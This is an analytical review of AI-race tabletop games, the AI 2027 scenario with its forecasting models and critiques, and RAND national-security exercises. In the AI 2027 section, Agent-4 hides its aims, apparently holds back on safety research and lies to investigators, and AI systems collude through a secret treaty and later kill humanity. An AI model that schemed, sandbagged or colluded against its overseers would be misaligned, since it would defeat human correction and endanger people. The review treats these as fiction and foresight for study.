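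The evidence is the facilitators' recollection. After each game, they were supposed to fill in a form describing its main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, but they did so for only 17 games. They had also written a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from that facilitator's games, and each then separately listed what he thought decision-makers should know, which patterns had recurred, and how his views had changed. The three then worked together to sort their answers into groups.

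Most games had 8 to 12 players. Pre-existing groups arranged 38 of the games. These groups included university courses, think tanks, students, insurers and four groups from AI companies. The other five games took place at conferences, with 20 to 60 players each.

### What the players did

The Chinese government and the Chinese company usually behaved as one team. Their players spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate. American companies also tended to side with their government, but they often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and they hid their actions from it much more often than the Chinese company did. Late in the game, China tended to nationalise its company, while the United States settled for a public-private partnership.

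The teams are two countries and one company from each, which makes national blocs likely. The facilitators also made nationalisation harder for the American team by requiring extra dice checks to represent opposition in Congress or lawsuits by the company. This is a sensible guess about American politics, but because the facilitators assumed it, the games are not evidence that nationalisation would be harder in the United States.

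**Espionage.** Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft on the last turn could erase a lead built over the whole game. In most games players also deceived each other, for example by signing a treaty against advancing AI capabilities while secretly continuing the research. The rules reward this behavior, since players can hide one policy action every round and a large enough lead in cyber power wins the game outright.

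The facilitators noticed that military build-ups were less destabilising than cyber build-ups, and suggest this may be because rivals can see military build-ups. That supports Sarah Kreps's view that hidden capabilities are more dangerous than visible ones, at least in raising the risk of war.

In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching the fourth level. For instance, China and Tencent might discover that Alphabet was close and launch a joint cyber operation to halt its project or steal the result. Some attacks were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved the ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to rush.

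Katzke and Futerman predict such attacks in *The Manhattan Trap*, but the game builds in their premise that the winner gains a decisive advantage, so a team that is about to lose has little reason to hold back. The games can therefore show how people behave once they believe that a lead will be decisive, but not whether it would be. They also cast doubt on deterrence by sabotage, since leading teams often continued until they were attacked. Real governments, though, would have years to make such threats understood, rather than the single afternoon the players had.

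The facilitators became more worried about war over AI after running the game. They now think the best way to avoid it is an agreement, made before anyone wins the AI race, that both democratic and non-democratic states can keep their independence. They also became more accepting of a Chinese victory under such an agreement, because it would be far better than a global catastrophe.

In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. This set American companies back significantly, but disruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI progress without stopping it. They also made the teams trust each other less.

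Government players mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while the companies were pursuing radically transformative AI. The facilitators say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The rules add to this effect by giving each government only ten policy actions to cover a simulated decade in a five-round game, whereas a real government has many departments that can work at the same time. Yet players seldom escaped the pattern, even after seeing the same cycle several times in one game.

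The American team also faces an election every two rounds, decided partly by dice, and its players often used their actions to help their party win. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually broke earlier agreements and tended to end badly. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that the race in the game was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that the same was happening in reality. But the players decide what a new president does, and the facilitators found that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

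Races often led to last-minute negotiations, but few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the final system jointly. When one did, somebody usually broke it. Facilitators could run a "defection check", asking each party in secret whether it would comply. Cheating was harder if the players had put effort into verification. Even so, an agreement among several parties is fragile under this rule. If each of four teams had an 80 percent chance of keeping its word, all four would do so only 41 percent of the time.

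Games ended best when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several rounds and backed their treaties with strong verification. Some players paused before the fourth level, which often prevented a catastrophe, although the facilitators thought such caution might be less realistic.

**Safety.** Companies spent a lot of time telling governments that AI safety was important, but neglected it until just before the end of the game or tried to get governments to pay for it. Once a team had fourth-level AI ready to use, the facilitator almost always offered it the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever did. This is probably the study's most striking result, since many players already worried about AI risk and the rules didn't force them to go ahead. But teams that waited risked losing the game to a rival or a thief, and any catastrophe they caused by going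 ahead would have happened only in the game.

### Who ran the games and who played them

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher designed the game, judged the moves and then wrote the study, so their beliefs could affect the results at every stage. They exchanged lessons between games, so their recollections are not independent. They were also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation.

Players can propose anything, so the facilitator's judgement matters much more than in a game with fixed moves. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a separate game that Gruetzemacher moderated in Paris for 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, he told the players this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. When no team spent anything on safety research, he told them an AI catastrophe was only a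 matter of time unless a war came first. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a model it was not sure was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology. The players chose to take the risk, but the rules and the moderator determined how bad the result was. TIME notes that the designers' view of AI as imminent and very likely dangerous is "baked into the game's rules".

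The records are also incomplete, with no forms for 26 of the 43 games, some of which took place nearly four years before the study. The study mostly describes frequency with phrases such as "quite a few games" or "a large minority", so readers cannot tell whether a pattern appeared in ten games or twenty.

Most of the groups came through word of mouth, and many players were from circles already interested in AI risk. All five conference games were held at effective altruism gatherings, and many people in that movement regard AI as a threat to human survival. Such players may have been more cautious than real executives, which would make the refusal to delay more worrying. They may also have known what kind of scenario the game was meant to show and acted it out.

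This matters most for the findings about China. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, one in Singapore, and none in China. The study describes the Chinese team as more predictable than the American one and at least as careful about safety. But most of the players were European or American, and the facilitators observed that many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The finding therefore reflects how people in the West who think about AI imagine the Chinese government.

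### The facilitators' defence

The study acknowledges most of these weaknesses. A colleague who had no games of his own to defend had the three facilitators write down their answers separately before comparing them. This limited their influence on each other during the study, but they could have influenced each other's views over the preceding four years.

They argue that a small number of teams is realistic because a few companies and governments hold most of the power over AI. In their early free-form games, actors without advanced AI research or direct authority over it rarely changed the outcome. They add that the players' knowledge should have made the moves more realistic, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

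Avin and colleagues have a stronger answer to the criticism that the game moves too fast. In 2020 they admitted that they had sped up the timeline, partly to make the game more dramatic. By 2024 the faster pace had proved closer to reality than their own median estimates, and AI progress since then has made it look even more reasonable. This is evidence that the technology tree is realistic, but not that the teams' behaviour is.

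Avin and colleagues also cite research on role-playing as a way to forecast decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices predicted decisions poorly when researchers asked them to put themselves in someone else's position, but groups who acted out the conflict with each other did much better. Nobody has yet been able to check role-play forecasts of a race to AGI against real decisions.

Gruetzemacher told TIME that he wanted players to leave with a "more visceral sense" of how quickly things could go wrong, and he does not claim that the game predicts the future. His aim is fair for a workshop, but it gives the facilitator a reason to let things go wrong, which weakens the game as evidence.

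The study recommends narrower games on particular risks. The charity that now runs Intelligence Rising has since made one about AI in science. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* lists it as a joint session with Google DeepMind and a British research agency. The facilitators would also like other teams to design games about AI futures, and to compare results from different parts of the world. Games with Chinese players and a Chinese facilitator would be a good first step.

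## AI 2027: a written scenario of a US-China race

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues, is a month-by-month story of a race to superintelligence. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The story specifies dates and quantities that a tabletop game can leave to the players and the dice.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" four years before AI 2027. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. They developed the scenario for their organisation, the AI Futures Project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more readable.

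### How they wrote it and what they claimed

AI 2027 was written in chronological order, starting from the present and covering the period up to mid-2025, then what would happen next, until it reached an ending. The draft was then discarded and restarted many times. The scenario draws on extrapolated trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. The race ending was written first, and the slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome as well, from roughly the same starting point.

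The AI 2027 team said that their goal was predictive accuracy and that neither ending was a recommendation, but admitted that "much of this is guesswork". They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best human coders was 2030. The most likely year can fall well before the median, because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier. Many readers missed this distinction, and in November 2025 the team added a note about it to the scenario's website.

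Kokotajlo and colleagues were more confident in the scenario's events through the end of 2026, which mostly extend existing trends. From 2027, AI in the scenario speeds up its own development, and they thought the real pace could be up to five times faster or slower.

### The plot up to October 2027

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, represents whichever developer is ahead, and DeepCent represents the leading Chinese developer. OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research, because faster research would help it compete with both China and its American rivals. By early 2026, its Agent-1 model has made the company's progress on algorithms 50 percent faster than it would be without AI.

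China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, much of it smuggled or outdated, and DeepCent is six months behind. The General Secretary has always distrusted software companies, but hawks in the party persuade him to start nationalising AI research. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by DeepCent. More than 80 percent of new AI chips go to a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station.

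Concentrating the chips doesn't make up for the shortage, and DeepCent's weaker models slow its research further. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, so it waits for a better model than Agent-1. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in February Chinese spies steal it in less than two hours. They use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers and copy about 4 percent of the model from each, slowly enough to avoid a spike in the data centre's traffic.

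A monitoring agent notices the transfer anyway. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut its zone off from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

Meanwhile, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain develop Agent-3, which from March 2027 can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. One advance behind Agent-3 lets it reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers, instead of in words. These lists can hold more than 1,000 times more information than text, but people can no longer check the model's reasoning by reading it.

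By September, Agent-4 is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its goals also no longer match its developers'. Training rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks and for seeming honest, but outside a few easily checked subjects, nobody could tell whether it actually was. OpenBrain wants it to design a successor that follows the company's rules, but Agent-4 secretly tries to make the successor serve it instead.

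The safety team finds some evidence of this. For example, adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been deliberately holding back. The team asks to suspend the model, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. The executives fear that a pause would give China the lead.

Several of these events also happened often in Intelligence Rising, including the late theft, the merging of Chinese teams and the neglect of safety near the end. This only weakly supports the plot, since both design teams assumed that the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage.

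### Where the endings part

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether the company may keep using Agent-4. Given the same evidence and the same lead over China, the committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

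In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which is soon advising most senior American officials. In November China is three months behind, and its researchers have frightened the General Secretary with evidence that AI may not stay under control. He offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President they should not stop while they are winning, and he agrees. Both countries then let their AI systems run a military build-up. In 2029 the two systems negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves their own aims, and in mid-2030 their joint successor releases biological weapons.

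In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

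OpenBrain recovers because the President has used emergency powers to give it the computing power of five other American companies. This raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent, about five times China's share. By April 2028 it has a superintelligence that follows instructions. The superintelligence built by DeepCent, its Chinese rival, doesn't follow instructions and betrays China by making a deal with the American system. A small committee of American executives and officials ends up controlling the most powerful technology in the world.

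The slowdown is brief, and the race resumes within months. By being cautious, OpenBrain loses its lead in time, as the leader does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but it still has a lead in computing power. Without the transfer of chips, the vote for caution might have put China ahead. The ending also requires researchers to solve, between October and January, a problem they had failed to solve for years.

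Human diplomats fail in both endings, and AI systems negotiate the only treaties. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they would choose the slowdown ending over the race ending, but would not recommend many of the decisions made in either.

### The models OpenBrain sells and the ones it keeps

| Model | OpenBrain has it | The public gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Early 2026, and a cheaper version in late 2026 |
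| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Not released |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | July 2027, as the cheaper Agent-3-mini |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Not released |
| Agent-5 (race ending) | November 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Safer-4 (slowdown ending) | April 2028 | May 2028, in a smaller version |

American competitors force most of the early releases. OpenBrain sells Agent-1 after several rivals, one of them with an open-weight model, have matched its previous product. It releases the cheaper Agent-1-mini as others are catching up again, and Agent-3-mini in response to rivals' models that nearly match the one it had in January. When no competitor is close, the company keeps its best model for research. Even Agent-3-mini is only a distilled version of Agent-3, which OpenBrain keeps internal.

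The releases mainly affect jobs and public opinion. After Agent-1-mini, the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. When Agent-3-mini comes out, companies almost stop hiring programmers, and investors put large sums into start-ups that build products on it. Tests before its release suggest that amateurs could use it to design a biological weapon if anyone stole the weights and retrained it. Sixty percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 percent approve.

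In AI 2027, the largest changes in government policy follow from models that OpenBrain has not released to the public. A private demonstration of Agent-2 moves AI from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. After the model is stolen, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and a leaked memo about Agent-4 later leads to the creation of an Oversight Committee. When rival companies release their own models in July, they lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the President's support.

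Allied governments know little about any of this. OpenBrain promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but the agreement defined deployment as external deployment only, so it doesn't cover Agent-2 or Agent-3. A real agreement that defined deployment this way would have the same gap.

The four-month gap between Agent-3 and Agent-3-mini is shorter than OpenAI's head start with GPT-4, but it matters more because research in the scenario has sped up so much. In June 2027, OpenBrain's newest product is still Agent-1-mini, while its staff manage hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3.

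### How a multiplier turns months into weeks

AI 2027 measures this acceleration with a progress multiplier, the speed of algorithmic progress with AI help divided by its speed without. Progress that would take a year without AI takes eight months at a multiplier of 1.5, three months at 4, about two weeks at 25 and a day and a half at 250.

The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms. AI 2027 estimates that this accounts for about half of AI progress, and that the other half comes from using more computing power. Computing power grows at its normal rate in the scenario, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress only about five times faster. A high multiplier also does not remove limits on what research can achieve. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, research with a multiplier of 100 would reach the same point in 18 to 37 days.

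The multiplier also explains why the committee worries about so short a lead. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. OpenBrain's multiplier was about 10 in June, so its two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. A two-month pause would erase that lead.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), estimates how long it would take to get from an AI that automates coding to superintelligence. It defines four milestones and, for each of the first three, estimates how many years human researchers would need to reach the next one without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips.

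| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, 30 times faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
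| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | December 2027 |

The story uses a multiplier of 4 instead of 5 for the superhuman coder. The forecast also gives a 15 percent chance that this coder would already be a superhuman researcher, which would make the four years unnecessary.

The multiplier rises exponentially between milestones. If a stage would take people Y years, and the multiplier goes from a to b along the way, the stage takes

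(Y/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a) years.

For the first stage, Y is 4, a is 5 and b is 25, which gives about 0.4 years, or just under five months. The 19-year stage takes three and a half months, and the 95-year stage takes eight weeks. Together, the three stages fit 118 years of human research into about ten months. If every multiplier were half as large, they would take about twenty months.

Most of these figures are guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them. They estimate the gain from each way faster coding could help, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts or stopping a failed one early, and multiply these gains to get an overall research speedup of 5.8 times, which they lower to 5.

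The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside because it felt too high. They built another estimate from informal polls. They thought a 30-fold speed-up would shrink to about 7, because researchers working 30 times faster would have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own time. They then raised the figure for more copies and greater talent and lowered it for a lack of diversity among the copies, which gave 26. An adjusted survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave 24. The two results are close, but one of the main inputs to both was a poll of eight people Kokotajlo and Lifland knew at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

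If a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the AI 2027 forecast's median date for superintelligence would be April 2028, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to after 2100. The story reaches superintelligence four months before that median because its authors had fixed the plot before they finished adjusting the forecast.

### Would the acceleration continue?

Critics often cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. They argue that if a tenth of AI research cannot go any faster, the whole cannot go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also choose better experiments, and so learn more from the same number. They are right that the law doesn't set a ceiling in that case, but the forecast then depends heavily on how much better than the best people an AI could be at choosing experiments,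 which nobody has measured.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, doubt that the process would keep accelerating. The dispute is about r, the number of times the value of an AI's research work doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the one before, and if r is below 1, each round comes slower.

The forecast implies an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model influenced it, estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Erdil and Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for data and for computing power to run experiments. Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match older results. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this undercounts abilities that the older algorithms could not have reached with any amount of computing power.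 The objection is fair, but such abilities are very hard to quantify, and a modest error in Davidson's later estimate would be enough to put r below 1.

### Objections to the 2025 timelines model

The takeoff forecast starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027. A separate supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, estimates when one might arrive. Its simpler method uses time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities. An AI's time horizon is the length of coding task it can usually complete, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months since then.

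The forecasters extended this trend from a 15-minute horizon, at 80 percent reliability, to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put that at ten years of human work, and another forecaster put it at six weeks. They gave a little under half probability to a "superexponential" version, in which the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

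A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code in June 2025, after the scenario had reached a very large audience. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* objects most strongly to the superexponential curve. The doubling times are 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, each 10% shorter than the last, and their sum never exceeds 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value.

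Going from 15 minutes to ten years, at 2,000 working hours a year, takes about 16 doublings. These take 73 months with a constant doubling time and 37 months on the superexponential curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would add only eight months. On this curve, the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last matters far more than how capable AI is today. The original model used the 10 percent figure with no uncertainty, although Lifland has since changed this.

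AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the general shape of the curve. It argues that an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, and ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity. The team also thinks that long tasks depend on similar skills, so an AI that can do a 1,000-year task needs to learn little more to do a 2,000-year one. The team now believes it should have given the superexponential version more weight. These arguments are good reasons to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but not to expect the bend to start in 2025 or to proceed at 10 percent per doubling.

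The critique also found that the model fit past data poorly. The team traced most of this to a bug in the code that calculates how much AI speeds up research, and fixing it moved the median date by nine months. The team admits that it didn't check the model against past data before publishing, and that the corrected superexponential curve fits as well as it does partly by luck. It paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Together, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder, under Lifland's assumptions, from August 2027 to November 2029, and reduced the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent.

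Titotal objects more broadly that nobody should base important decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The team answers that people have to act on some view of when AGI will come, for instance when deciding whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is true for readers who know how weak the model is, but someone who saw only the graphs could easily have become more confident than the evidence justified.

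### The December 2025 model

In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the team's separate timelines and takeoff forecasts with a single model. The new model predicts that coding will be fully automated about three to five years later than the team had previously forecast, largely because it predicts less help from AI before that point.

The date when AI can do all the coding depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research before then. If six years of human research remain, they would take three years with an average multiplier of 2, but five with an average of 1.2. Measurements of how much models already speed up work at Anthropic, discussed later, are relevant to the choice of multiplier.

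The events in the scenario could still happen in the same order despite the delay, but the conditions would be different. Three to five more years might be enough for China to make many more of its own chips, or for American companies to protect their model weights properly.

### The account of China

The author biographies on the website mention no expertise on China, and the Chinese side of the story is much thinner than the American one. Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence challenges the whole plot. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly anticipate this, since their General Secretary avoids the race until mid-2026 and changes his mind only when his advisers convince him that China is losing. But in late 2026 dozens of strong Chinese developers were still competing with one another, so a merger like the one in the story must have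 been at an early stage, if it had begun at all.

It is also debatable whether DeepCent could stay so close with about a tenth of the world's computing power. AI 2027 puts it six months behind in mid-2026, which matches many Western experts' estimates of the real gap that September. AI 2027 argues in its notes that DeepSeek's R1 made the gap look smaller than it was. R1 came out a month after the full version of OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI had probably had a model as good as R1 for some months. AI 2027 also accepts that chips would limit what China could do with a stolen model. In the scenario, DeepCent has Agent-2 but still works at only half OpenBrain's pace.

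The theft is essential to the plot because it brings DeepCent close enough for the committee to fear a pause. Without it, the case for continuing to use Agent-4 would have been much weaker. AI 2027's summary says that no American project was on course to be secure against theft by a state by 2027. In the story, OpenBrain reaches the third of RAND's five security levels in 2026, but keeping out a determined government requires the fourth or fifth. If real companies had better security, the United States might have a long enough lead to slow down without seizing anyone's chips.

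The story also leaves out the effects of Chinese model releases. DeepCent threatens the United States through espionage, computing power and the risk of war, but none of its models changes American prices or policy. A nationalised developer might well keep its best models secret, which would justify this from 2027 onwards. The omission is harder to justify for 2025 and 2026, when Chinese companies were publishing the weights of some of their strongest models.

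## RAND's exercises on a Chinese AGI programme

AI 2027 scripts both results of the committee vote on which its ending depends. RAND has instead put similar decisions to current and former American officials and to policy analysts. Its "Day After AGI" exercises give them two hours to advise the President on an AI crisis. In one, Two Moonshots, the crisis begins with news that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year.

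### The format

Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who discuss a security problem before the President decides. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), each exercise has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation, and a facilitator who plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The role-play is light, so someone playing the Secretary of State represents the State Department's interests but doesn't have to imitate whoever holds the job.

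Each exercise has two turns. In each turn, an expert briefs the committee, and the participants ask questions, discuss options from their imaginary staff and recommend a course of action. The crisis usually worsens in the second turn. Afterwards, the participants reconsider their first recommendations, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that politics and technology are much as they are today unless they are briefed otherwise. Everyone is on the same side, so nobody wins or loses as players do in Intelligence Rising.

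Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to address them all in advance. Notetakers therefore record the questions participants tried to answer and the capabilities and "playbooks" (prepared plans) they wished they had. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

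Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". He counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 hours of play, with 13 to 14 people in a typical run. RAND has since run hundreds of these games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies tell the committee that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on the $200 billion programme and hopes to finish it in 12 months. The committee has to judge for itself whether that timeline is realistic.

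This premise goes well beyond what outsiders know of Chinese policy. A January memo from the American think tank SCSP (2025) named two Chinese national programmes that openly aim for AGI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence does fundamental research and trains researchers, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence draws on cognitive science and neuroscience. Neither resembles a crash programme with a one-year deadline. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about a Chinese race also count against the premise, though an unlikely scenario can still be worth preparing for.

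In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support. The United States may now be ahead, but the committee's only evidence is the company's claim.

Participants spent much of their time discussing what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and suggested giving companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Some of this would come too late to affect a 12-month race, since power plants and grid connections usually take longer to build. Data could help sooner, but it would make the resulting model a more valuable target for Chinese spies.

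They also wanted the government to build its own understanding of American and foreign frontier AI, and to agree on a framework for working with the companies. These recommendations make sense even if the Chinese programme fails or the American company is exaggerating. The larger disagreements, over how far to speed up American AI or slow down China's, depended on three judgements.

### Is the claim true?

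The committee had to assess two technical claims: the timetable implied by the Chinese programme and the company's statement that it had reached AGI. The company's statement is hard to assess even with full access to the model, because people disagree about what AGI is. Smith and colleagues mention definitions that require an AI to do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, and others that stress how quickly it could reach superhuman capability. A company's AI could meet the first kind of definition but not the second. The company's claim would then be true in a sense, but the argument that a small lead compounds might not apply, because it depends on rapid self-improvement.

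American officials could ask the company to let them test its model, but they would have to assess the Chinese programme indirectly, through spying and the resources it consumed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. At a meeting convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), two members of Congress and a group of experts discussed which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous. These basic questions were still open in 2026, so a real committee would probably have struggled with them too.

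### Would being first give a lasting advantage?

Participants debated exactly how a Chinese AGI would endanger the United States. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether the first country to get AGI would keep its advantage, and what it would gain in the long run. RAND's Jim Mitre told a Senate subcommittee about one possible danger. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike".

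The more strongly participants expected a lasting advantage, the more seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. The mathematical models would predict this, since a bigger prize makes restraint harder.

Participants also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage for an entente with China. In the moratorium model's terms, the first group was thinking mainly about W, the winner's advantage, and the second about C, the cost of a catastrophe. Better intelligence about China might narrow the disagreement over W but would do little to resolve the disagreement over C.

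Predd and Baker, who both worked on *Two Moonshots*, have since tried to bring such camps together. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), they and their colleagues call for a global security architecture that would keep relations among competitors stable enough for longer-term work on AI's benefits.

### How much time is left?

Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. How much time they thought was available depended on how they defined AGI. If AGI means a sudden jump to superhuman ability, a few weeks' delay could matter a great deal. If it is one stage in gradual improvement, the government has time to check the claim and consult its allies.

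In the first turn, the committee needs to know how soon China could have AGI. If the American company really has AGI by the second turn, as it announces, the committee instead needs to know how long the United States can stay ahead. That depends on theft and imitation as much as on China's own research.

An emergency programme that bypasses normal procedures and alarms China is easiest to justify if the claim is true, the advantage will last and there is little time to act. Someone who doubts any of these three judgements has a reason to start with less drastic steps, such as testing the company's model.

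RAND's method partly explains why the reports emphasise judgements like these. Its analysts look for the issues on which decisions depended, so they are likely to find some in every scenario. The useful finding from Two Moonshots is therefore which judgements mattered. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten runs with 119 participants of an exercise about an AI-designed virus, also reports that recommendations depended on issues such as whether AI was a game changer for biological weapons or merely made existing threats worse.

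### Why an announcement can work like a release

The company in Two Moonshots hasn't released anything, but its claim could still affect the race in two of the ways a release does, by alerting rivals to what may be possible and by alarming governments. Mitre began his Senate testimony with a similar case, asking what Washington would do if a company announced that its forthcoming model could do the work of a million programmers from the top 1 percent. Officials would have to start planning before anyone outside the company had used the model.

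An announcement is harder to interpret than a release. Once a model is public, rivals and independent testers can try it and may expose an exaggerated claim within a week. Until then, outsiders have to consider who is making the claim and what they might gain from it. A company asking for government money has an obvious reason to exaggerate its progress, while one that feared nationalisation might have a reason to play it down.

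If China learned of the claim, it would probably have even less evidence than the American committee. But it could watch Washington's response, and a large support package might look like confirmation that the company had AGI, even if the committee had approved it only as a precaution. China might then expand its own programme, which American intelligence would report as further evidence of a race. This is the same security dilemma, but here it could start with a company's description of its own product. The exercise ends before China can respond, so participants never had to deal with the effects of their advice on Chinese plans.

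### Robot Insurgency and the problem of blame

In Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025, the committee has to advise the President on a cyberattack before it knows who is responsible. The attack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems in the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world. Participants favoured very different responses depending on whom they suspected.

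| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Close partner |

The participants saw that the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for China's help with computer networks. They feared further attacks if they waited for better evidence, and that fear made them favour more aggressive action. They found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

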